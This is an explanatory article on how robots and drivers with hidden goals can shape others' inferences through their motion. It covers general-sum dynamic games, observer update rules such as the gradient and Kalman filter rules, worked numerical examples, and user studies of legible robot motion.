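# Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information

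## Games over time in which one player's goal is hidden

Intent demonstration means choosing actions partly to influence what others infer about one's goal. Drivers do this routinely. A driver merging onto a motorway knows how much of a hurry they are in, but the drivers already in the lane have to guess from the car's movements whether it will push in front of them or wait. The merging driver can anticipate that guess, and may speed up earlier than the merge requires so that the car behind slows down in good time. Speeding up early uses extra fuel and makes the ride less comfortable, and it helps only if the other drivers understand it and respond. A driver in no hurry could also speed up early to get the same response.

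Control engineers and roboticists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They ask when a player with a hidden goal should reveal it, and how much the player should change its actions to do so. *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) presents the problem in general form, with the merging driver as its first example.

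There is evidence that drivers can settle who goes first through motion alone. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) put nine pairs of people through a simplified merge. The two drivers could not see or hear each other, and had only the pedals and a view of both cars from above. Every trial began on a collision course, and neither car had right of way. The pairs crashed in 28 of 990 trials. They usually took longest to settle who would go first, and crashed most often, when neither car had a head start in position or speed. However, all participants had the same instructions (hold your speed, don't crash), so none had a private reason to hurry, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can convey a hidden goal through motion.

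### State, policy and cost

A dynamic game is a game played over a series of time steps. Its state, x, collects the physical facts that matter at a given moment: on the motorway, the positions and speeds of all the cars. At each step t every player i picks an action uⁱ, such as how hard to accelerate. The dynamics, a rule f, then turn the present state and everybody's actions into the next state:

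xₜ₊₁ = fₜ(xₜ, uₜ¹, …, uₜᴺ)

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action for every state it might find itself in. A cost function puts a number on each combination of state and actions, and each player wants its own costs, added up over the whole game, to be as low as possible. (Economists usually write payoffs instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.)

Games can be classified by how the players' costs relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes an example due to Hexner, in which an evader tries to finish close to a private target while a pursuer works out where the target is and tries to keep the evader away from it. In a common-payoff game, all players have the same cost, so they are in effect a team. General-sum games place no restriction on how costs relate, but they typically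 fall between these extremes, with objectives that *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) calls "competing—but not necessarily opposite". For example, two merging drivers both want to avoid a crash but disagree about who should brake. In such a game, a player whose hidden goal is discovered may find it easier to get one part of what it wants and harder to get another.

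The standard prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own policy. The form of a policy depends on what the players can see. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classical cases. Under open-loop information, the players see only the starting state and commit to a whole sequence of actions. Under feedback information, they see the current state before every move. To find a feedback Nash equilibrium, one works backwards from the last step, finding actions for each possible state that are best replies to each other. Those actions determine what each state is worth to each player, and these values are used to solve the step before, and so on back to the start. The equilibrium condition therefore holds at every state, including states that play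 never reaches, which rules out empty threats. For example, a driver cannot force others to brake by threatening to ram them, because ramming would not be the driver's best action if they didn't brake.

*More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) points out that open-loop and feedback equilibria often differ greatly in general-sum games. Feedback equilibria are usually much harder to compute, except in linear-quadratic games. In these games, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state x and the players' actions uⁱ, and costs are quadratic, so missing a target by ten metres gives four times the cost of missing it by five. Player i's cost at each step has the form xᵀQⁱx + uⁱᵀRⁱuⁱ, sometimes with linear terms added, where Qⁱ and Rⁱ are matrices of weights. The equilibrium policies are linear in the state, plus a constant where the costs have linear terms, and solving coupled Riccati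 equations step by step from the end of the game gives their coefficients.

Cars that steer have nonlinear dynamics, but the method can be extended to them by approximation. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues start with a guess at every player's policy and simulate the game to get a trajectory. Near that trajectory, they approximate the dynamics as linear and each cost as quadratic, solve the resulting linear-quadratic game, move the policies a small step towards its solution, and simulate again. On a laptop, this solved a three-player road intersection with 14 state variables in under a quarter of a second. The procedure is not guaranteed to converge. A single-player solver can check that each step lowers the cost, but when several players have conflicting costs, there is no single cost to check. If the procedure does converge, it finds an equilibrium of the last approximation, which omits some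 of the ways one player's costs depend on another's actions, so the result may not be even a local equilibrium of the original game. Li and colleagues use this method for their nonlinear examples.

Equilibrium also idealises human behaviour, so the theory fits machines built to follow it better than it fits human drivers. Siebinga and colleagues found that the drivers in their study held the accelerator steady and changed it at a few key moments. Someone who recomputed the best action at every instant would not drive this way.

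### What the observers do not know

Everything so far assumes that the players know each other's cost functions, which game theorists call complete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied the case where they do not, which had been hard to analyze because it seemed to lead to an infinite regress. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's production costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

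Harsanyi bundled everything private about a player, including its costs and information, into what he called the player's type. A lottery draws the types before play begins, and each player sees only its own. The rules of this new game, including the lottery's odds, are common knowledge, so it is a game of complete information. The players don't see the lottery's full outcome, but game theorists already called this imperfect information and had some methods for handling it.

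Intent demonstration needs only a one-sided version, in which a single player, the informed player, has more than one possible type. Its types differ only in the intent parameter θ, a number or short vector that determines its cost function. For example, θ might be a target position or a weight for how aggressively the player drives.

The word "intent" can mislead here because θ is a goal rather than a plan. The policy chooses an action based on both the goal and the situation, so the same θ can lead to braking in one state and accelerating in another. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) instead uses "intention" for a driver's plan, which the driver communicates through position, speed and acceleration. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), which sorts 200 models of driver behaviour, separates intentions (what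 a driver is about to do, such as change lane) from traits (lasting parameters such as preferences and driving style). A degree of aggressiveness is a trait in this sense, but a target lane is closer to the border because the review counts navigational goals as intentions. θ doesn't have to describe a state of mind either, since a thermostat's θ is the temperature on its dial.

In the model of Li and colleagues, the informed player knows every player's cost function. The other players, called observers, know the game and the form of the informed player's cost function, and lack only the value of θ. Everyone knows who is informed and who is not. Each observer holds an estimate of θ, either a single value or a probability distribution, and uses an update rule to revise it after each action. The observers' initial estimates are common knowledge, so the informed player does not have to guess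 them. This assumption stops Harsanyi's regress early.

This is a strong assumption. In practice, robots usually know only their own objectives, as *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) stresses, and have to infer everyone else's. The one-sided model isolates one part of that problem.

Li and colleagues note that their problem does not reduce to a complete-information game with deterministic dynamics, since the observers do not know θ and it may take infinitely many values. This is consistent with Harsanyi's approach, because his substitute game contains a lottery and so is not deterministic. His approach could still be used in principle, but it is hard because what an observer should conclude from an action depends on how each possible type of informed player would have acted, and how each type should act depends on what observers will conclude. In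 a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the players' actions and the observers' beliefs are consistent with each other. *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026), which considers unknown parameters as an extension of its own linear-quadratic model, notes that no general closed-form solution exists for such problems even with a single player. Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the observers a fixed update rule and letting only the informed player take that rule into account when planning.

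### A game with two moves

A very small game has most of these features and needs no more than school algebra. There are two players, A and B. A is the informed player and has a goal θ, which is a point on a line. A moves first and picks a number u. B, the observer, sees u and then picks a number v. Their costs are:

- A pays (u − θ)² + (v − θ)².
- B pays (v − bθ)².

A wants both its own move and B's move, v, to equal θ. B wants v to equal bθ, where b is a fixed number that both players know and that measures how far their interests agree. At b = 1, B wants the same v as A. When b is between 0 and 1, they agree on the direction of v but not the distance. At b = 0, B wants v to be 0 whatever θ is, and when b is negative, B wants v to be in the opposite direction from θ.

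Suppose B does not know θ and holds a probability distribution over it. B's expected cost is (v − b × mean)² plus a term for B's uncertainty that does not depend on v, so B plays b times the mean. If B instead has a single-value estimate, it plays b times that value. A's cost grows with the distance between v and θ, so B's belief affects A's cost unless b is 0.

With complete information the stake disappears. B knows θ and plays v = bθ whatever A has done. A cannot move v, so it has only its own first term to look after, and it plays u = θ. This is the only feedback Nash equilibrium. B pays nothing, and A pays (1 − b)²θ², which is the price of the disagreement between them. For θ = 10:

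| b | A plays u | B plays v | A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| ½ | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| −½ | 10 | −5 | 225 |
| −1 | 10 | −10 | 400 |

Even the last row is not a zero-sum game, because B has its own target for v and stops there, whereas a zero-sum opponent would push v as far from θ as it could. At b = 1, the game is effectively a team problem, because the only term missing from B's cost is (u − θ)², which B cannot affect.

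The small game is simplified in that θ appears directly in B's cost. In the continuous model of Li and colleagues, the observers' cost functions do not contain θ. The observers use their estimate of θ to predict what the informed player will do next, and then respond to that prediction. For example, a driver in the motorway lane cares whether a stranger is in a hurry only because it affects whether the stranger is about to cut in.

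### From reading intent to showing it

The question came out of work on planning for robots and self-driving cars, which for some years studied hidden goals from the observer's side. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) presents a typical planner, which estimates the weights in other drivers' cost functions while driving among them, updating 40 times a second in a three-player game. It assumes that the other drivers already know everyone's objectives, partly so that the robot doesn't have to "estimate the estimates" of the others. The other drivers therefore make no use of their extra information and play the equilibrium of the complete-information game, as if the robot knew as much as they do.

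A more active observer probes the other player to learn about it. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) have a self-driving car edge towards a neighbouring driver's lane to find out whether the driver is paying attention, since an attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not. The car's reward includes a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, which the designers have to weigh by hand against the driving task. Hu and Fisac (2022) dropped the bonus in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot accounts for its own future beliefs when planning, so it probes only as far as it expects the knowledge to improve its performance. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) continues this line of work with a planner for motorway merging.

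In all of this work, the player who lacks the information has to infer it. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) had already considered what happens when the human knows that the robot is learning. People then begin to teach. In one example, the teacher visits both high-reward locations to show that there are two. Li and colleagues turned this into a problem for the informed player in a general-sum game, where the learners also act and have their own goals. The informed player plans for how its actions will change both the learners' estimates and the physical state, such as the position of a car.

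## How observers infer a goal from actions

An informed player that plans around the observers' estimates has to know how they form them. Li and colleagues assume that it does, and they give the observers a simple way of learning. Before play starts, an observer solves the complete-information game for every possible value of θ. Each solution is a feedback Nash equilibrium with two halves, a policy π¹(x; θ) for the informed player and a policy π²(x; θ) for the observer. The observer then goes through the same routine at every step:

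1. It plays π²(x; θ̂), where θ̂ is its current estimate.
2. It predicts that the informed player will choose π¹(x; θ̂).
3. It sees the action u that the informed player really chose, and shifts θ̂ so that the prediction would have come closer to u.

The observer imagines a game in which everybody already agrees that the goal is θ̂. This is wrong in two ways, because the real goal is θ and because the informed player knows that the observer is still learning. The observer corrects the first mistake as it sees more actions, but never corrects the second.

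In control engineering, a player uses certainty equivalence when it acts on an estimate as though it were correct. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) note in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* that this is optimal for a single controller with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. It usually isn't optimal in other settings, because it ignores what the controller could learn from its own actions. An observer that uses certainty equivalence never chooses an action in order to learn more about the other player's goal.

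### How the goal enters the action

In a linear-quadratic game where θ is a target position, the informed player's equilibrium policy has the form

π¹(x; θ) = Kₓx + K_θθ

where Kₓ and K_θ are matrices that may change from step to step. Ren and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, point out why a target is so convenient. Expanding the squared distance (x − θ)² gives x² − 2θx + θ², so the target affects only the linear term of the cost in x. The quadratic weights are the same for every target, and the observer can solve the game for all of them at once.

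The size of K_θ determines how much the goal θ affects the action. Suppose a player at position x chooses a move u to minimize (x + u − θ)² + ru², where r is the weight on effort. The best move is u = (θ − x)/(1 + r), so K_θ is 1/(1 + r). At r = 0, a change of 1 in the goal changes the action by 1. At r = 9, it changes the action by only 0.1, so an observer has to infer the goal from much smaller differences in action.

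### The gradient rule

Li and colleagues use two update rules. The simpler one keeps a single-value estimate and adjusts it by gradient descent, which means taking a small step in the direction that reduces an error fastest. Here the error is half the squared difference between the action and the prediction, ½‖u − Kₓx − K_θθ̂‖². Its gradient with respect to θ̂ is −K_θᵀ(u − Kₓx − K_θθ̂), and stepping against it gives

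θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ + αK_θᵀ(uₜ − π¹(xₜ; θ̂ₜ))

The bracket is the prediction error. K_θᵀ converts it from units of action into units of the goal and gives most of the correction to the components of θ that affect the action most. The step size α sets how far the observer moves. (Li and colleagues define the rule without the ½, which would double the correction, but leave out the factor of two in their proof. Halving α has the same effect.)

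In the two-move game, A's complete-information policy is u = θ, so K_θ = 1. Suppose the true θ is 1, B's initial estimate is 0, and A can repeat its move several times before B moves. With α = 0.5, B predicts 0, sees 1 and raises its estimate to 0.5. It then predicts 0.5, sees 1 again and raises its estimate to 0.75. The error in B's estimate starts at 1 and halves with each of A's actions.

### The Gaussian rule

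The other rule keeps a full probability distribution. The observer's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, and it treats each action as the equilibrium action plus random noise of variance r. (This r has nothing to do with the price of effort above.) With a single action and a single parameter, write k for K_θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the action, so the new belief is proportional to

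exp(−(θ − μ)²/2Σ) × exp(−(u − Kₓx − kθ)²/2r)

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the new belief is also normal. The coefficient of θ² gives its variance, and its peak gives the mean:

1/Σₜ₊₁ = 1/Σₜ + k²/r

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + G(uₜ − π¹(xₜ; μₜ)), with G = Σₜk/(k²Σₜ + r)

As before, the observer corrects its estimate in proportion to the prediction error, but the factor G, called the gain, now follows from the observer's uncertainty. The numerator of G is the covariance between the goal and the action. The denominator is the variance the observer expects in the prediction error, which is the sum of the noise r and k²Σ, the variance in the action due to the observer's uncertainty about θ. If the observer thinks actions are noisy, or is already confident about the goal, G is small and a surprising action changes its estimate little.

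This is the Kalman filter, a standard tool for navigation and tracking, used here to estimate a goal instead of a position. Li and colleagues use the multi-parameter version with r set to 1. When the policy is not linear in θ, they replace k with the slope of the policy at the current mean. The rule is then an extended Kalman filter, and its answer is approximate. Le Cleac'h and colleagues avoid slopes by solving the game for a few sample goals around the mean and comparing the predictions with what happened.

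With prior variance 1, noise variance 1 and k = 1, the first gain is ½ and the variance falls to ½. The second gain is then ½/(½ + 1) = ⅓. If A keeps playing u = 1, the two rules run as follows:

| Actions seen | Estimate, gradient rule | Mean, Gaussian rule | Latest gain | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | ¼ | ¼ |
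| 4 | 0.94 | 0.8 | ⅕ | ⅕ |

Under the Gaussian rule, the observer's mean estimate is the average of the prior guess and every action seen so far. All actions therefore end up with equal weight, but early ones move the estimate most when they arrive, and an observer who acts at every step relies on them for longest. Under the gradient rule, an action loses weight as newer ones arrive. After four actions, the latest has a weight of ½ and the first only 1/16.

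The Gaussian rule looks slower here because it assumes the actions are noisy, and in this example they aren't. If they had noise of variance 1, the gradient estimate would keep fluctuating, and the variance of its error would level off at ⅓. The Gaussian rule's error variance would reach ⅓ after two actions and keep falling. Le Cleac'h and colleagues also let the goal drift a little, which adds some variance back at each step and stops the gain from falling to zero. In the example, adding a variance of ½ after every action would hold the gain at ½ and reproduce the gradient rule exactly.

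### Passive play reveals the goal

Li and colleagues prove that an informed player can quickly bring the observer's estimate to the true value. Their Proposition 1 covers two-player linear-quadratic games in which the observer uses the gradient rule and the informed player's complete-information policy is linear in x and θ. It requires K_θ to have full column rank, so that any change in θ changes the action. It also requires a step size α for which the largest singular value of I − αK_θᵀK_θ is below 1, so that this matrix shortens every nonzero vector. Under these conditions, the informed player has a policy that reduces the observer's error at every step to at most c times its previous value, for some constant c < 1.

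The proof is short. Let the informed player use its complete-information policy, u = Kₓx + K_θθ. The observer predicted Kₓx + K_θθ̂, so the prediction error is K_θ(θ − θ̂), and the state drops out. Substituting this into the gradient rule and subtracting θ from both sides gives

θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θ = (I − αK_θᵀK_θ)(θ̂ₜ − θ)

Each step multiplies the error by a matrix that shrinks every vector. If c is the largest singular value of any of these matrices, the error after n steps is at most cⁿ times the initial error. In the numerical example, c is ½.

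The policy in this argument is passive play, so the proposition holds for an informed player who makes no attempt to teach. Li and colleagues do consider something more active in their proof, adding a term βK_θ(θ − θ̂) to the action and choosing the β that gives the smallest factor. But their reason for the smallest factor being below 1 is that it is already below 1 at β = 0, which is passive play again. The proposition therefore doesn't establish that demonstrating is faster. It can be: with β = 1 in the example, A plays 2 instead of 1, and B's estimate jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step, at some cost to A's task. (If α were 1.5, B would overshoot, and the fastest lesson would be an understated action of ⅔.)

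The result also doesn't hold for the Gaussian rule. In the example, the error under that rule falls as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼. Each step removes a smaller share of the remaining error, so no constant below 1 bounds the ratio of each error to the previous one. The mean still converges to θ if play goes on long enough.

Li and colleagues compare their method with passive play, the natural baseline for judging demonstration. In the two-move game with θ = 10, suppose B starts from an estimate of 0 and uses either rule with the numbers above. A plays u = 10, B's estimate becomes 5, and B plays 5b. At b = 1, A's cost is 25, compared with 0 under complete information. At b = ½, it is 56.25 instead of 25. At b = −1, it is 225 instead of 400, because B underestimates θ and so moves less far in the direction that A dislikes.

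### When actions leave the goal open

K_θ has one row for each action dimension and one column for each parameter, so it can have full column rank only if there are at least as many action dimensions as parameters. In the linear-quadratic setup of Li and colleagues, θ formally has as many components as the state, which is usually more than the number of controls. The condition can still hold in practice if only a few components are unknown, as in their experiment with two robot arms, where the only unknown is one coordinate of the handle that an arm wants to grab. It fails at any step where the action comes too late to affect how well the player reaches its goal, because the player then acts the same way whatever θ is.

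Suppose there are two parameters and one action, u = θ₁ + θ₂, and the true parameter values are (1, 0). Starting from the estimate (0, 0) with α = 0.5, the observer sees u = 1 and moves to (½, ½). Its prediction is now right, so it stops learning, though both parameter estimates are wrong. If the policy at the next step is u = θ₁ − θ₂, the observer predicts 0, sees 1 and moves to (1, 0), which is correct. So an observer may be able to infer a goal over several steps even when no single action reveals it, if the policy depends on the goal differently at different steps.

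Researchers call the general problem an inverse game. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) defines an inverse dynamic game as estimating a game's parameters from observations that may be noisy, partial or missing. The observer may also be a player. Much of this work analyzes play after it has happened. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) fits the players' objectives and full trajectories together to a recording of play. In simulations, this handled noise better than reconstructing the trajectories before inferring the objectives. Such methods look for the parameters that make the observations most likely. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) notes that they return a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

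They also face an ambiguity that better data can't remove. Doubling all of a player's costs leaves its behaviour unchanged, as do many less obvious changes. Ren and Kamgarpour describe all the costs that produce a given equilibrium policy. In their numerical example, with three state variables and one control per player, there are 13 unknown cost entries and four equations for each player at each step. Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, characterise the full set of matching costs for games with no end date and find the same ambiguity. Even recovering the policy requires the recorded play to visit enough different states, a condition they call persistence of excitation.

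The effort example shows both problems. A player at x = 0 that moves by 5 could have a target of 10 and an effort weight of 1, or a target of 50 and an effort weight of 9. A second move from x = 2 would distinguish the two cases, because the player would move by 4 in the first and by 4.8 in the second. Li and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by assuming that the observers know everything about the cost function except θ.

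A parameter can also be identifiable in principle and still be very hard to measure. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, make this point about economists who infer firms' profits from their decisions to enter markets. To learn how a rival affects a firm, the economist needs to see the firm respond to different behaviour by the rival. Three rival policies with entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 satisfy a rank condition, but the economist would need an enormous sample to learn anything from them. In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data. The same scaling applies to the Gaussian rule, where each action adds k²/r to the precision 1/Σ, so a hundred actions at k = 0.1 reveal as much as one action at k = 1.

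In driving simulations by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, some parameters were much easier to infer than others. Within 12 seconds, their planner cut its median error about other drivers' desired speed by a factor of 100 and about their desired lane by a factor of 20, but its error about their aggressiveness only by half. Their model represents aggressiveness as a low penalty for being close to other cars, and when the cars are far apart, the penalty is zero for everyone. They argue that the remaining error hardly matters, because a parameter that has no effect on behaviour can't make the predictions worse. That is a fair answer for an observer, but it doesn't help an aggressive driver who wants others to make room early, since ordinary driving won't reveal the driver's aggressiveness until the cars are close.

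### Error and uncertainty

One of Li and colleagues' hypotheses is that demonstration makes observers "reduce uncertainty faster". They test it on the robot arms, where the observer holds a single-value estimate with no measure of uncertainty. They instead measure how quickly the error between the estimate and the true goal shrinks.

Under the Gaussian rule, the formula for the variance contains k, r and the previous variance, but not the action u. In a linear-quadratic game where θ is a target, k depends only on the time step, so the observer could calculate every variance before the game starts. An exaggerated action moves the mean further but doesn't change the variance. The informed player can therefore make the observer more or less accurate, but the observer will be equally confident either way.

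*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) describes the same thing for a single agent that tracks its position with a noisy sensor. When the agent's actions simply add to its position and the noise is constant, all actions are equally informative. If the noise variance instead grows with distance from 0, as 1 + x², staying at 0 yields about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit), while moving to 2 yields about 0.17. An informed player could also use this, for example by moving to where the observer can see it clearly before showing what it wants.

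The goal can multiply the state instead of adding to the action. If θ is how sharply a driver corrects a deviation x from the middle of the lane, the policy is u = −θx, and the slope k is −x. With prior variance and noise variance both 1, the observer's variance after one action is 1/(1 + x²). A driver in the middle of the lane reveals nothing about θ, and one 3 units off leaves the observer with a variance of 0.1. Wang and colleagues study a controller that has to learn an unknown multiplier of its own input, and their formula has the same form, with the input in place of x. In such games, and in nonlinear games generally, the informed player can make observers more certain by steering to states where different goals call for clearly different actions. Observers can steer too. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), a player who moves first picks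 the action that maximises the Fisher information about the second player's cost. In the Gaussian example, Fisher information is the k²/r that each action adds to the precision.

### Why the observers learn slowly

In the robot arm experiment, the red arm's goal is to reach one handle of a pot, and the silver arm has to take the other. The silver arm initially believes that the red arm is heading for the centre. Under passive play, the silver arm moved towards the centre and corrected itself only at the last minute. When the red arm planned for the silver arm's learning, the silver arm's estimate converged faster, even with little weight on demonstration. It is slightly unclear how much of this improvement comes from the red arm's actions, because Li and colleagues describe the passive baseline as using a Kalman filter and the silver arm as using the gradient rule. If the comparison mixed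 the two, part of the improvement could come from the update rule.

A cleverer observer would not have needed the help. The observers know the policy π¹(x; θ) for every θ, and they see the state and the action without error. If K_θ has full column rank and the informed player plays passively, they can solve for the goal after one action:

θ = (K_θᵀK_θ)⁻¹K_θᵀ(u − Kₓx)

In the two-move game, this reduces to θ = u, so B would know the goal before moving, and A would do exactly as well as under complete information. The Gaussian rule gives the same answer as r goes to 0, and the gradient rule does so in the example if α is 1. Even an observer who doesn't know the policy can learn it quickly from exact data. Ren and Kamgarpour show that noise-free actions in a limited number of sufficiently different states are enough to recover the policy exactly, and that four states are enough in their three-variable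 example. The slow learning that makes demonstration valuable in these linear games is therefore an assumption, made through the choice of α or r.

There are good reasons to assume that an observer doesn't solve for θ exactly from each action. Ren and Kamgarpour note that inputs such as acceleration are hard to measure accurately, and with noisy measurements the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Human drivers also don't follow equilibrium policies exactly, so an observer that solved for θ afresh at every instant would see a driver's goal jump around even when it hadn't changed. The observer may also be wrong about what the other player knows. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) finds that a learner's estimates are biased when it treats a peer who is also learning as fully informed. Solving for θ exactly would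 be riskiest with an informed player that exaggerates. If A doubles its action to 2 to help an observer that it expects to be slow, an observer that solves for θ exactly will conclude that the goal is 2.

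## Acting to inform compared with acting for the task

An informed player that doubles its action to help a slow observer is exaggerating. Roboticists have a theory of exaggerated movement for observers that only watch. In a second theory, the observer also acts, but both players have the same goal.

### Legible and predictable motion

Suppose a robot hand reaches for one of two objects side by side. The direct path is the most efficient, but for much of the way an onlooker can't tell which object the hand is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the right instead, the onlooker can tell early on that it is going for the right-hand object. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish legible motion from predictable motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, so it maximises P(G | ξ), where G is the goal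 and ξ is the path. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects to see, so it maximises P(ξ | G).

The score for legibility is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* as the motion unfolds:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ₀:ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ₀:ₜ is the path up to time t. The weight f(t) is typically T − t, where T is the duration of the motion, so early certainty counts more than late certainty.

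The formula needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects efficient motion, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely in the observer's eyes as its cost rises. With an approximation that treats the cost as quadratic, Bayes' rule then gives

P(G | ξ₀:ₜ) ∝ P(G) exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

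where S is the start, Q is the current position, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. A goal gains probability when the remaining cost of reaching it falls. The cost of the path so far does not appear, because it is the same for every goal and cancels.

Suppose the hand starts at 0 and reaches for the right-hand of two objects, which are both 4 units ahead, 1 unit to either side. The reach takes one unit of time, the cost of a path is half its squared speed integrated over that time, and V_G is half the squared distance to the object. If the observer initially considers both objects equally likely, the odds in favour of the right-hand one are e²ˣ, where x is how far the hand has moved to the right. Moving forward doesn't change these odds. Halfway along the direct path, x is 0.5 and the observer gives the correct object a probability of 0.73. If the hand has swung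 out to 1.5 by then, the probability is 0.95. A path with sideways position 5t − 4t² reaches 1.5 at half-time and returns to 1 at the end. Its legibility score is 0.84, compared with 0.65 for the direct path, and its cost is 11.2, compared with 8.5.

Here, unlike under the Gaussian rule, exaggeration also makes the observer more certain, because a belief of 0.95 in one object leaves only 0.05 for the other.

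The model does not limit the swing, because the odds keep growing with every further unit to the right. Dragan and Srinivasa show that maximising legibility alone can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable. A real onlooker would eventually decide that the hand is reaching for neither object, or that the robot is broken, but the observer in the model compares only the two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore maximise legibility subject to a limit β on the cost of the path.

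### What people infer from a robot's movements

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether legible and predictable motion differ. Their videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects by either a direct (predictable) or an exaggerated (legible) path. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct guesses scored higher. The legible reach scored 6.75 on average and the predictable reach 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two paths was statistically significant, but path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

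Other viewers imagined the reach first and then rated how well the video matched it. The direct path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought the hand was too big and would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would move one joint at a time. A planner that uses the wrong idea of efficient motion will misjudge what its movements convey, and people have little basis for a shared idea of efficient motion for a robot arm.

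A second experiment tested the limit on cost, using the dot and seven paths, ranging from the direct one to one with β = 320. Among 297 viewers, scores rose until β = 40 and then levelled off. There was no clear sign of the expected fall at high values, perhaps because most viewers of the most extreme path stopped the video almost immediately and didn't judge the middle of it. When another 90 viewers had to watch the first half of the motion before answering, they were less confident at β = 320 than at β = 40, and they believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither object.

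All these viewers sat and watched. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor also has to move, and may need different information. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot. One moved to make its destination clear, three moved to show which side they would pass on, and the fifth had no legibility term in its planner.

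| What the motion was meant to convey | Conflict settled before closest approach | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted to the walker (angular momentum method) | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the walker (offset target method) | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| Passing side, picked at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

Making the destination clear didn't help, because the robot could only be going to the other end of the hallway. The direct path already showed that destination most clearly, but it led straight at the walker. So it matters which θ is chosen, even before deciding how to convey it. Here the useful θ was the side the robot would take, and in two of the versions it changed during the encounter as the robot responded to the walker.

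The times in the table are harder to interpret than the ratings. Goyal and colleagues counted a conflict as settled once the predicted gap between robot and walker stayed above 0.8 metres. They chose this measure after the experiment because the walkers' answers about how quickly they could tell the robot's goal did not differ between versions. The predicted gap also widens when the robot gets out of the way, and the robot did more of the avoiding when it signalled a side. The random version's results rule out the explanation that the robot did well by following the local custom about which side to pass on. That version kept to the customary side in only about half of its encounters, yet its conflicts ended much earlier than those of the non-signalling robot, which ended up on the customary side 76% of the time. But the random version also moved aside early, so the walkers may have benefited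 from the extra room as much as from the information.

Goyal and colleagues then had 45 new people listen to an audio passage while walking and answer questions about it on a phone. The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted walkers more, but the data did not support this. The benefit in movement was about the same as before. Conflicts ended 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach with the two adaptive versions, and 0.81 seconds before it with the version that signalled nothing. Ratings of the robots no longer differed. The distracted walkers may have responded to the motion without thinking about it, or just filled in the questionnaire less carefully.

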